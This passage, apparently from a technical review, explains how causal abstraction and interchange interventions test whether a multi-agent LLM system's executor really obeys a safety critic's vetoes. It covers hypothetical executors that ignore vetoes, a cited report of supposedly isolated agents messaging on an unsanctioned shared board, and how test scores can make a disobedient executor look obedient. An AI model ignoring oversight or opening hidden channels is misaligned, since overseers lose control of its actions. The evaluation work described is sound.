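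These change rates depend on the same labels that guide the method, so they cannot show whether the labels are correct. The change rate was only 2 per cent with the emotion classifier, even though it had the weaker F1 score. The new method also did better in 72 to 82 per cent of cases on a comparison of the texts' overall similarity, which did not use the labels. Pona and colleagues mention as limitations the computation needed to draw many samples and the difficulty of choosing good labels for some tasks.

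Their approach also differs from the theory of alignments by letting the meaning of a text depend on its context, as it must for "option 2". In an alignment, each value map must depend only on its own group. A critic's reply such as "same objection as before" or "see point 3" violates this requirement, because it can change from a veto to a pass when a tester moves it to another run. The easiest solution is to instruct the critic to write replies that make sense on their own.

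### One label, one effect

A label that covers texts with different effects can cause a mismatch even if the judge assigns every label correctly. Suppose the planner adds a backup when the critic vetoes a plan because it could destroy data, and removes expensive steps when the critic vetoes a plan because of its cost. The tester takes a run with a cost veto and replaces that veto with a data veto from another run. Both replies have the label "veto", so the description predicts the same revision as before, but the planner adds a backup. The test counts this as a mismatch, although the planner addressed the critic's objection.

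The requirement that failed here is the *abstract invariance condition*, which lets two low-level values share a label only if they have the same effects on the rest of the description. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, illustrate it with cholesterol. LDL cholesterol raises the rate of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it, so "raise total cholesterol" has no definite effect until someone specifies which type to raise. They add that people who simplify data usually assume the condition without being able to check it.

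Whether the condition holds also depends on what else the description includes. If the only outcome in the description is whether the executor acts, a cost veto and a data veto may have the same effect, since both stop the plan. They differ only once the description includes the revision. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is the right level of detail for this bird, but it would be too coarse for one that pecked only at crimson.

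One way to repair the veto description is to split the label into "veto for cost" and "veto for data loss". This makes the description longer, and the tester must then check that all vetoes under each new label have the same effect. Xia and Bareinboim instead propose keeping the coarse label and treating the lost detail as noise. In their *projected abstractions*, setting the verdict to "veto" means drawing one of the possible vetoes at random, in proportion to how often each normally occurs.

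Xia and Bareinboim give an example from insurance. Two companies sell the same two cheap plans. Claims are approved 90 per cent of the time under the better plan and 10 per cent under the other. The better plan makes up 80 per cent of the cheap plans sold at the first company and 20 per cent at the second. If an analyst merges the two plans into one label, "cheap", the chance of approval after choosing a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The simplified model also needs a direct arrow from company to approval, because knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan the customer got. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a diagram with such extra arrows captures exactly the constraints that hold among the simplified variables.

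This is a problem for the veto description. The critic mostly vetoes database plans over data and purchasing plans over cost. If the simplified model has only the single label "veto", it needs an arrow from the original plan to the revision, even if the planner considers only the critic's objection. The same arrow would appear if the planner ignored the objection and reconsidered the plan on its own. To separate these cases, a tester can replace the critic's whole reply while keeping the original plan fixed. If the revision follows the new objection, the arrow was needed because the label left out the reason for the veto.

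The noise also depends on how often the critic objects for each reason. If the company installs a critic that objects to cost more often, the planner will respond to the label "veto" with different revisions, even though the planner is unchanged. A projected abstraction can describe the current system accurately, but it is a poor guide to what will happen if the company replaces one agent.

*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) measured whether messages with the same label were interchangeable in a small trained system. Four modules sharing one small language model worked in a relay on arithmetic word problems. The first module read a starting number, and each of the others could apply an operation to it. They passed each other learned vectors instead of text. The proposed label for each message was the running value, a whole number from 0 to 16. The test replaced a message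 with one from another problem that had the same running value.

In six systems where each module had access only to its own part of the problem, the answer stayed correct in 94 to 100 per cent of these swaps. Marincat also trained ten systems in which every module had access to the whole problem, and only one of them learned to solve new problems well. In that system, the answer stayed correct in 12 to 25 per cent of swaps. Deleting the messages ruined its performance too, so it needed them. But the effect of a message depended on the problem it came from, which a test that only deletes messages would not have shown.

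Marincat tested the swaps only on problems that the systems had answered correctly, and had only one successful full-view system to examine. Limiting what a module can see also shows it which part of the problem to handle, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. Agents that exchange ordinary text may well behave differently. Still, many agent frameworks show every agent the full conversation, so it would be unwise to assume that the agents' messages are interchangeable.

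### When jobs and agents do not match

The veto description has one agent for each job, but many systems don't divide the work this way. Suppose one agent writes a plan and then checks it in the same reply. If the plan and the check are in separate paragraphs, each can have its own group. A tester who replaces the plan must then have the model write the check again, since the old check refers to the old plan. If the agent mixes planning with checking throughout, the text can't be divided into a plan and a check. The designer can merge the jobs into one variable, "checked plan", and give up any claim about how checking affects planning. The designer can also split the work into two calls to the model, but this creates a different system, and testing it provides little evidence about the old one.

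In the opposite case, several agents share one job. Suppose three critics each reply, and the description has a single verdict, decided by majority vote. The group for this variable contains all three replies, and the value map counts the votes. To guarantee a veto, an experimenter must replace two replies with vetoes, because two approvals would outvote a single veto. For the description to hold, a 2–1 veto must also have the same effect as a unanimous one. An executor that reads all three replies might stop when all three critics object but go ahead when only two do, in which case the single label "veto" is too coarse.

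### One verdict per round

Critics often review a plan, send it back and review it again. Written as one variable each, the plan depends on the verdict and the verdict depends on the plan, which forms a loop. The interchange intervention is defined only for models without loops, so the designer has to unroll this one by giving each round its own variables. If the critic always reviews twice, the rules are:

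- *Verdict 1* is "veto" if plan 1 is unsafe, and "pass" otherwise.
- *Plan 2* is the same as plan 1 after a "pass", and a revision of it after a "veto".
- *Verdict 2* is "veto" if plan 2 is unsafe, and "pass" otherwise.
- *Action* is "act" if verdict 2 is "pass", and "hold" otherwise.

If some runs end early, the variables for the missing rounds can take the value "not reached".

After replacing verdict 1, the tester has to let the system produce plan 2, verdict 2 and the action again. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that play repeated games, where changing one action changes the history that informs every later decision. An experiment that changes one choice without replaying the later rounds can miss the change's effect on the whole system.

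Unrolling also lets a tester check claims about particular rounds. In the rules above, verdict 1 affects the action only by changing plan 2. To test this, the tester replaces verdict 1 but keeps plan 2 and verdict 2 as they were in the base run. If the description is correct, the action will not change. An executor that is less likely to carry out any plan with an earlier veto would fail the test, even if it always follows the latest verdict in plans that pass both reviews.

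A designer might keep the loop and say that the planner and the critic continue until they agree. Geiger and colleagues allow models with loops, and they use bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, to show how such a model can arise from a step-by-step process. A model with a loop can summarise bubble sort by treating any sorted list as a solution. Such a summary describes where the process may end but does not predict what happens when a tester replaces the verdict in the first round.

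### Channels that the description leaves out

A swap can also fail because the original verdict remains elsewhere in the executor's input. Suppose the executor obeys the critic and does no screening of its own, but its prompt includes the full conversation history as well as the critic's latest reply. The tester replaces only the latest reply, so the prompt now contains both verdicts. Suppose also that the executor holds back whenever either verdict is a veto. Given a false "pass" on an unsafe plan, it holds back because the original veto is still in the history. Given a false veto on a safe plan, it also holds back. System C, whose executor requires approval from both the critic and its own screening, behaves the same way, so the tester would wrongly conclude that this executor screens plans too.

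The mistake is in the alignment, which left the history unmapped. If the tester also replaced the verdict in the history, the executor would act on a false "pass", as the description predicts. There may be other copies of the verdict in a summary, the shared notes or a planner's message that quotes the critic. The tester can find many of them by reading the code that connects the agents. To check the remaining unmapped parts, the tester can replace them with their counterparts from another run while keeping the plan and verdict fixed. If the action changes, the description has left something out. When agents sample their replies, the tester needs a statistical test to tell a real change from chance.

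Marincat's restricted systems had a stronger safeguard, because the network's design prevented each module from reading the other modules' parts of the problem. When Marincat cut all the messages, all ten restricted systems fell to exactly chance level, 1 in 17, as expected if no other route existed. Agents with access to files, tools or the web have no such guarantee, since they can create routes that their designers never planned. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI agents described as isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board.

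## Experiments inside single networks

A tester can copy a message from one run to another because the message is text in a known place. But an agent's network processes its input in layers, each of which represents every token by a long list of activations, and nothing marks which activations encode the verdict. To change an agent's activations rather than its messages, a tester has to rely on methods developed for single networks, and needs answers to the objections against those methods.

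### Searching for a variable by rotation

A concept rarely has a dedicated neuron. Suppose that the sum of two neurons' values in an executor reflects the critic's verdict, and their difference reflects the length of the plan. The values are 3 and 1 in the base run (sum 4, difference 2) and 1 and 5 in the source run (sum 6, difference −4). If a tester copies only the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run, the values become 1 and 1, and neither their sum of 2 nor their difference of 0 matches either run. To insert only the source run's verdict, the tester needs the source run's sum of 6 and the base run's difference of 2, so the values must be 4 and 2.

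Using the sum and the difference in place of the raw values amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees, apart from scale and sign. In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024), learns it from the effects of swaps:

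1. Choose a variable in the description, a place in the network (a layer and a token), and the number of rotated dimensions that will stand for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the activations at that place with a matrix R, which starts out random.
3. Replace the chosen rotated dimensions of the base run with those of the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
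4. Make the same swap in the description and work out the output it predicts.
5. Adjust R slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat this for many pairs, then test the final R on pairs that played no part in the training.

If *h* stands for the activations, the altered activations in step 3 are

*h*′ = R⁻¹[(1 − *m*) ∘ R*h*(base) + *m* ∘ R*h*(source)].

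Here *m* is a list with a 1 for each dimension the tester swaps and a 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Testers usually report the result of the test in step 6 as the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

R is an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves all distances between activations. It can rotate or reflect the space they lie in, but it cannot stretch or bend it. This limits how much of the match can come from the map instead of the network.

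### The Alpaca study

With DAS, the tester has to guess how many dimensions to swap. For a list of 1,024 activations, trying every number would mean training 1,024 rotations at every place in the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which removes the need to guess. It replaces the zeros and ones in *m* with values in between, learns where the swapped block should begin and end, and gradually pushes the values back to zeros and ones.

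The researchers applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters that is small and old by current standards. Earlier work of this kind had used only small networks trained for a single task. Alpaca was given a lower and an upper price limit and an amount between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and had to answer "Yes" if the amount lay between the limits and "No" otherwise. It was right 85 per cent of the time. The two limits were always between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because the model made too many errors outside that range.

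Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Candidate algorithm | Variable to swap | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether the amount is below the upper limit | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
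| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two limits as one unit | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

An example shows why a high score here means more than a record of correct answers. Suppose the base input has limits of 4.00 and 9.00 and an amount of 2.00, which is too low, while the source input has limits of 1.30 and 8.55 and an amount of 9.50, which is too high. The correct answer to both is "No". The left-boundary algorithm stores "not above the lower limit" for the base and "above the lower limit" for the source. If the tester moves the source's value into the base run, the algorithm treats the base amount as above the lower limit. Since 2.00 is below the upper limit of 9.00, the algorithm then predicts "Yes", which neither run would give on its own.

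The two successful algorithms are compatible, since the left-boundary version is the same as the other except that it makes the second comparison as part of the output rule. The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker than the evidence for these. Wu and colleagues searched only seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, and only at tokens from the first digit of the amount onwards. Alpaca might store the limits as a unit at the earlier tokens where it reads them. Wu and colleagues warn that a search may also miss an alignment that exists. They report the best of three training runs for each algorithm, because training can get stuck on a poor rotation.

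### Finding the place faster

DAS still has to train a rotation at each place where the variable might be. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) finds promising places without this training. Over many pairs of inputs, it records how swapping each variable changes the description's output and how a swap at each candidate place changes the network's output. It then matches variables to places whose swaps have similar effects, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing up two collections with the least total mismatch.

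PLOT can work in stages, first choosing a layer and then looking for the relevant part within it. The tester can then swap the matched parts directly or run DAS only in the chosen layer. Chang and colleagues tried both on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using multiple-choice questions about colours. The description had one variable for the position of the right answer and another for the letter at that position.

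| Method | Average IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 0.896 | 510 minutes |
| DAS in the layers chosen by PLOT | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone, in two stages | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
| Learned masks, without PLOT or DAS | 0.857 | 15 minutes |

Adding PLOT to DAS mainly saves time. The combination took about a twentieth as long as full DAS, with slightly lower accuracy. On a small network that adds binary numbers, it was 3.6 times as fast as full DAS and equally accurate. But learning a mask, which selects the dimensions to swap, did almost as well as PLOT alone on the questions and was the fastest method.

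PLOT alone also performs a looser kind of swap, multiplying the difference between source and base activations by an adjustable strength, using the strength that gives the highest IIA on a separate set of pairs. Unless the combined factor for a dimension is 1, neither run produced the inserted value. Such a value lacks the advantage of a true interchange, in which the source input fixes what the value means. Chang and colleagues say a high IIA supports a match on the pairs they evaluated but does not establish an exact abstraction.

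### Training a network to fit its description

*Interchange intervention training*, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, trains the network to fit a fixed alignment, whereas DAS learns an alignment for a fixed network. The designer first decides which activations will stand for which variable. The network then learns from both ordinary examples and swaps. When a swap gives a different output from the one the description predicts, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. If the error on swaps falls to zero, the description is a causal abstraction of the network for those inputs and swaps.

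Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this method on a visual task with handwritten digits, a navigation task with written commands, and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method gave better results than training on several tasks at once or adding more training examples, and the resulting networks followed the intended description more closely.

For an existing agent system, this is a repair rather than a test. A builder whose executor ignores vetoes could train it on swapped verdicts until it obeys them. The description would then be true of the new executor, but it was still false of the old one. A good score on the training swaps is also weak evidence of how the new executor handles other plans and other critics, so the builder would still have to test it on fresh cases.

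### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map between activations and variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function, applied to each layer separately. They proved that the test then becomes worthless under five assumptions:

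- **Countable inputs.** One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts of finite length.
- **No lost inputs.** Two different inputs never lead to the same activations at any layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
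- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

Given these, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network for all interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues summarise this as "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm". The theorem is narrower, because it requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs. That requirement does not help to tell systems A, B and C apart, since they all agree on ordinary inputs.

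The proof builds a suitable map layer by layer. Suppose a tester looks for the critic's verdict in the activations of system B's executor, which ignores the critic. Ordinary runs can produce only countably many lists of activations, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. A map can therefore give every ordinary list its own number in each coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the entire input, including the verdict, so the tester can label any coordinate "verdict".

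The tester now takes this coordinate from a run with an unsafe plan and inserts it into a run with a safe plan. No ordinary run produces this mixture, because its coordinates correspond to different inputs, so the map can turn it back into any activations not already used. The description predicts "hold", and the map can use one of the uncountably many settings of the activations that make the executor hold. The same procedure works for every other swap. The executor passes the whole test while still ignoring the critic, because the map itself contains the description's predictions.

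Such a map exists in theory, but training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks in place of rotations. Their first task, comparing two pairs of objects, was the one Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network solves. With rotations, the IIA for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, as earlier work had found. With the more complex maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the best of five attempts with the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent.

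The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Complex maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training. They also matched it fairly well to the two smallest models after training, although these never learned the task.

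Untrained networks violate the theorem's last assumption, so the results on them do not illustrate it. These results are more worrying in practice, because they show that a learned map can supply the ability to solve the task as well as the structure of the solution. But the complex maps did not fit everything. A third algorithm for the first task, which begins by copying one of the objects, stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. The IIA on the second task was also low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

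### An older argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers were debating a similar problem long before these experiments. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun. If we label the first "reads the plan", the next "vetoes it" and the next "holds", the rock has gone through the steps of our veto system. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him matched the word processor WordStar.

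In the best-known reply, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers argues that an implementation must do more than match a labelled history. It must also behave as the program would in circumstances that did not arise, and its separate parts must correspond to separate parts of the program. Nobody has reason to think the rock would have "acted" if the plan had been safe. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, because its consistency condition covers interventions as well as ordinary runs.

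Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that the counterfactual requirement can still be too weak. Putnam chose labels freely for the states that occurred, and with an unrestricted map a researcher can also choose them freely for the states that occur only after a swap. The map can then satisfy the requirement by construction.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends an account of implementation based on causal abstraction despite such worries. It argues that questions about computation and representation are best pursued together with questions about generalisation and prediction. This is a reason to reject the labels on the rock, since we can't use them to predict what the rock will do next. It also fits the experiment with new names, where the complex map matched its training cases but captured nothing that carried over to the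 new ones. But generalisation is a matter of degree. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new test cases when the names were familiar, even in untrained networks, so a tester has to decide how different the new cases must be.

### Who restricts the map

Allowing only simple maps is the obvious response to the theorem, and there is good evidence that it helps. With an unrestricted map, all four algorithms in the Alpaca study could have scored perfectly on the questions that Alpaca answers correctly, but with rotations two of them scored well below that. In the largest Pythia model, a rotation's score rose during training roughly as the model's own ability did, whereas a complex map scored nearly 100 per cent from the start.

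The restriction to rotations is hard to justify. It makes sense if networks store concepts along straight directions in the space of activations, an assumption called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Many concepts seem to be stored this way, but Sutter and colleagues cite studies of recurrent networks and of sentence structure that found exceptions. They suspect that their own results favour the hypothesis, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn some of the task. Wu and colleagues also saw scores above task accuracy, but attributed them to swaps that happened to put the model in a better state.

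If the restriction is too tight, a true description may fail instead. These opposite risks are the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers had the same dispute over how complex to make *probes*, classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations, and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

In practice, the person who runs the test chooses the restriction and often hopes for a particular result. The choice is most credible if the tester makes it before seeing any scores and applies the same kind of map to rival descriptions and to an untrained copy of the network. If the map fits those equally well, the original match is weak evidence for the original description. The final test should also use inputs that differ substantially from the training inputs, as the new names did.

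Swapping whole messages between agents avoids most of this problem, because the tester copies the text unchanged instead of rewriting it with a learned map. The problem can return if the tester has a language model adapt the inserted message to its new setting. An executor that ignores ordinary vetoes may still stop for some unusual wording, and a program that searched for that wording would make the executor look obedient.

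### A plausible description that failed

Tests with activations can also contradict a description that behaviour seems to support well. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) studied how multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, keep track of a changing scene. In one task, a model sees several pictures of a room and reads two instructions, such as "remove one painting" and then "add one painting". It must then say how many paintings the room has. The natural description is that the model counts the paintings, stores the number, and applies each instruction to it.

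The behaviour of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, partly supports this. When Zhang and Lu asked only for the initial count, the model was right in 100 of 160 cases. In 50 of those 100, it gave the wrong final count when it had to work from the pictures, but the right one when the prompt stated the initial count. It also solved every problem that gave both the count and the instructions in words. The model can therefore often find the number and can carry out the instructions, which gives some reason to look for a stored number that connects the two.

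Zhang and Lu tested for such a state with interchange interventions on the same model's activations. The answer changed in only 13 of 384 interventions, and never to the one that the inserted state implied.

All 371 unchanged answers counted as failures, so the description must have predicted a different answer each time. If the places had held some other important quantity, swapping them would probably have changed many answers in unexpected ways, but the swaps had little effect of any kind. This counts against the claim that the model keeps the state at those places in a form that later steps use. The model might still store the state elsewhere, or spread it over several layers and tokens so that changing one of them has no effect.

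The evidence is also narrower than the number 384 suggests, because the interventions were repeated attempts on 16 pairs of problems from ten families, an average of 24 per pair. Even if the 16 pairs were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with swaps that work for up to about 17 per cent of pairs. The result also concerns a single model. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses interchange interventions on five models from three families, with two to twelve billion parameters, so a wider test of Zhang and Lu's description would be practical.

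## Measuring a partial fit

The two successful algorithms in the Alpaca study matched about 85 per cent of swaps. Under the exact definition of causal abstraction, both fail just as they would with a score of zero, because a single mismatch makes the equation false. Systems built on language models will nearly always produce some mismatches, so a tester needs a way to state how wrong a description is and in which cases.

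### A description that is nearly true

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replaced the requirement of equality with a limit on distance. Their definition starts from a distance *d* between high-level states, which is 0 when two states are identical. If *i* is an intervention on the running system and *u* stands for everything the model takes as given from outside, such as the task, the description's error is

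error = max over *i* and *u* of *d*( τ(L[*u*, *i*]), H[τ′(*u*), ω(*i*)] ).

The exact definition requires the two states to be equal. The extra map τ′ translates the outside conditions and is chosen to give the smallest error. A description is an *approximate abstraction* with error α if this maximum is no greater than α. When α is 0, the definition reduces to the exact one.

Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance, because the choice depends on which mistakes matter. In the veto example, suppose every wrong action counts as a distance of 1. Then system B, whose executor ignores the critic, and system C, whose executor needs approval from both the critic and its own screening, both have an error of 1. But acting despite a veto is usually worse than holding back after a "pass". If the first mistake counts as 10 and the second as 1, system B has an error of 10 and system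 C still has an error of 1, because it never acts against a veto.

Rewriting the rules of a nearly true description cannot always correct it. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which three low-level variables form a chain and the description merges the first and third into one. A designer would do the same by using a single variable, "plan", for both the planner's first draft and the revision it writes after the critic's verdict. No set of rules without a loop can then fit the system exactly, so the designer has to change the variables, for example by giving each round its own.

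A description can also have a low error without being useful. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, point out that a model with one variable and one possible value always has zero error. The equivalent for agent teams is "the system does something", which is true of every team. They therefore propose adding a penalty for lost information. In their small example, removing the stress variable from a model of environmental stress, smoking and cancer gives zero abstraction error but an information loss of about 0.44. A description with fewer distinctions has fewer ways to be wrong, so a tester who improves a score by merging labels should check whether the improvement comes from lost information.

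### Worst case or average

The definition above takes the worst case over all outside conditions and all interventions. For models that include chance, Beckers and colleagues average over the outside conditions but still take the worst intervention. They also define a version that measures the probability of an error of at least β, for researchers who care about serious errors but can tolerate small ones.

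These choices can produce very different figures for the same system. Suppose a tester inserts a veto into runs on 1,000 plans, and the executor acts anyway in 5 of them. The tester also inserts a "pass" into runs on the same plans, and the executor always acts as it should. In ordinary use, 10 per cent of the critic's verdicts are vetoes. If every wrong action counts as 1, the results are:

| How the tester combines the errors | Error |
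|---|---|
| Worst plan, worst verdict | 1 |
| Average over plans, worst verdict | 0.005 |
| Average over plans and over verdicts as they normally occur | 0.0005 |

A safety claim such as "the critic always blocks unsafe plans" needs the first measure, and the five failures refute the claim. The third measure suits a claim about usual behaviour, such as "the executor normally does what the critic decides". It would be misleading as evidence about vetoes, because it averages over all verdicts and most of them are passes.

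Testing can refute a worst-case claim but cannot prove it, because the worst plan may be one nobody tried. If 300 randomly chosen swaps produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that limit applies only to plans like those in the sample, and an attacker would look for different ones. Only the connecting code can guarantee that the critic always blocks.

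The tester must also choose how to treat the many texts that count as the same verdict. Beckers and colleagues allow the tester to weight each low-level change by how likely it is to be the one that carries out the high-level change. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. One could in theory do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do so, and that change would get little weight. For a veto, the tester would weight each reply by how often the critic writes it. Strange replies that the critic almost never produces would then have little effect on the measured error, which is reasonable for a claim about this critic but not for one about any critic the company might install.

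Later work has kept both ways of combining errors. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) defines the overall error as the worst one across all interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) averages over interventions but takes the worst case over every distribution of outside conditions within a chosen distance of the observed one. A company that expects its mix of tasks to change moderately could reasonably use this kind of measure.

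### Why a high score can mean nothing

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average. For *n* swaps, it is

IIA = (1/*n*) × the number of swaps *i* for which output(τ(L[*i*])) = output(H[ω(*i*)]).

Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) more generally as the expected share of matches when swaps come from a probability distribution the tester chooses. They show that IIA is a special case of approximate abstraction, with a score of 1 for a matching output and 0 for any other. They also note that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the description's accuracy on ordinary runs. The choice of pairs therefore determines how much the tester can learn about causes from the score.

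This becomes a serious problem when one kind of input is much more common than the other. Suppose that 90 per cent of plans are safe and the tester draws the base and source plans at random. Both are safe in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs, and both are unsafe in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Each of the two mixed cases makes up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent. The executor in system A obeys every verdict. As before, neither the critic nor the executor's own screening makes mistakes.

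| Base plan | Source plan | Share of pairs | Does the description predict a changed action? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 81% | no | match | match | match |
| safe | unsafe | 9% | yes | match | mismatch | match |
| unsafe | safe | 9% | yes | match | mismatch | mismatch |
| unsafe | unsafe | 1% | no | match | match | match |
| **IIA, all pairs** | | | | **100%** | **82%** | **91%** |
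| **IIA, only pairs with a predicted change** | | | | **100%** | **0%** | **50%** |

System B scores 81 + 1 = 82 per cent, although its critic has no influence. System C scores 81 + 9 + 1 = 91 per cent. The description predicts a changed action in only 18 per cent of pairs. System B matches the description in none of these pairs, and system C matches it in half of them.

The inflation gets worse as unsafe plans become rarer. If 99 per cent of plans are safe, system B scores 98 per cent on random pairs and system C scores 99 per cent. An evaluation of a critic that guards against rare disasters would therefore produce the highest scores when there was the least evidence to support them.

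A tester can fix this by running equal numbers of all four kinds of pair and reporting each kind's score separately, along with how common that kind is in ordinary use. A tester who can report only one number should report the score on pairs with a predicted change. Even that score can hide a large difference, as with System C, whose 50 per cent combines 100 per cent on false vetoes with 0 per cent on false passes.

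Pairs with no predicted change are still useful as a control, but the tester should not mix them into the main score.

Comparing two descriptions calls for a different selection, because each one predicts changes in different pairs. The useful pairs are those for which the two descriptions predict different outputs. In the corrected veto description, for example, the executor acts only if the plan is safe and the verdict is "pass". This description disagrees with the original only when the base plan is unsafe and the source plan is safe. Only 9 per cent of random pairs meet that condition, so most swaps in a random sample would not help to decide between the two.

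### Agents that vary from run to run

Language-model agents usually sample their replies, so the same swap can lead to different actions. A description can therefore agree with the system in two ways. It agrees *in distribution* if, under every intervention, each action occurs as often as the description predicts. It agrees *run by run* if it predicts the right action in each run, given the same chance events. Beckers and colleagues use agreement in distribution to define exact abstraction between probabilistic models, and run-by-run agreement to define approximate abstraction.

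Suppose one executor ignores the verdict and acts whenever a hidden coin lands heads. Another acts if the coin lands heads after a "pass" or tails after a veto. Both act in half of all runs, whatever the verdict, so comparing frequencies cannot distinguish them. But if the coin's result is held fixed, changing the verdict always changes the second executor's action and never changes the first's. Agreement in distribution is enough to support a claim about how often the system acts, but a claim that the veto stopped a particular deletion needs agreement run by run.

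Keeping the chance events the same is hard with language models. A tester who runs the model directly can reuse the same random numbers, but a new message in the prompt changes the probability of every later word. One different word early in the reply can lead to a different answer. Tests on agents will therefore often have to compare the frequencies of outcomes over many runs.

If a tester scores individual runs against a description that names one action for each case, variation between the system's runs limits the score. The tester can estimate this limit by running the unaltered system twice on each input. Suppose the two runs end in different actions 9.5 per cent of the time. If the executor takes its more common action with the same probability *q* on every input, two runs differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which equals 0.095 when *q* is 0.95. Even a description that always names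 the more common action can then match only 95 per cent of runs.

The limit is lower if the variation is concentrated in a few inputs. If the executor is completely unpredictable on 19 per cent of inputs and consistent on the rest, two runs again differ 9.5 per cent of the time (0.19 × 0.5), but the best possible score is 0.81 + 0.095, or 90.5 per cent. If swapped runs vary as much as ordinary ones, a description that scores 90 per cent may therefore be close to the best possible of its kind. Swapped runs may well vary more, because the inserted message concerns another plan, so it is worth repeating some swaps too.

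Alternatively, the description can include probabilities, such as "after a veto, the executor holds back 90 per cent of the time". The tester then repeats each kind of swap many times and compares the observed frequencies with those probabilities. Even after 100 repetitions, an observed rate of 90 per cent still has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) measure the gap between two such sets of frequencies with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. They explain it with a guessing game. One player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or draw an outcome from the model. The other player sees the intervention and the outcome, and estimates the probability that the outcome was real. The distance is 0 if the outcome never helps the second player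 and 1 if it always reveals the answer. If the executor always holds back after a veto according to the description, but does so 90 per cent of the time in reality, the distance is about 0.23.

### Finding where a description holds

Suppose an agent system scores 70 per cent, counting only pairs with a predicted change. The executor might fail to follow three in ten verdicts on plans of every kind, or it might follow every verdict on plans of fewer than 20 steps and none on longer ones. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second the description is accurate within a limit that the designer can state.

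Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding such limits in single networks. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs on which the network gives the right answer, so that ordinary mistakes do not count against the description.
2. Find a candidate alignment by any standard method, such as distributed alignment search (DAS).
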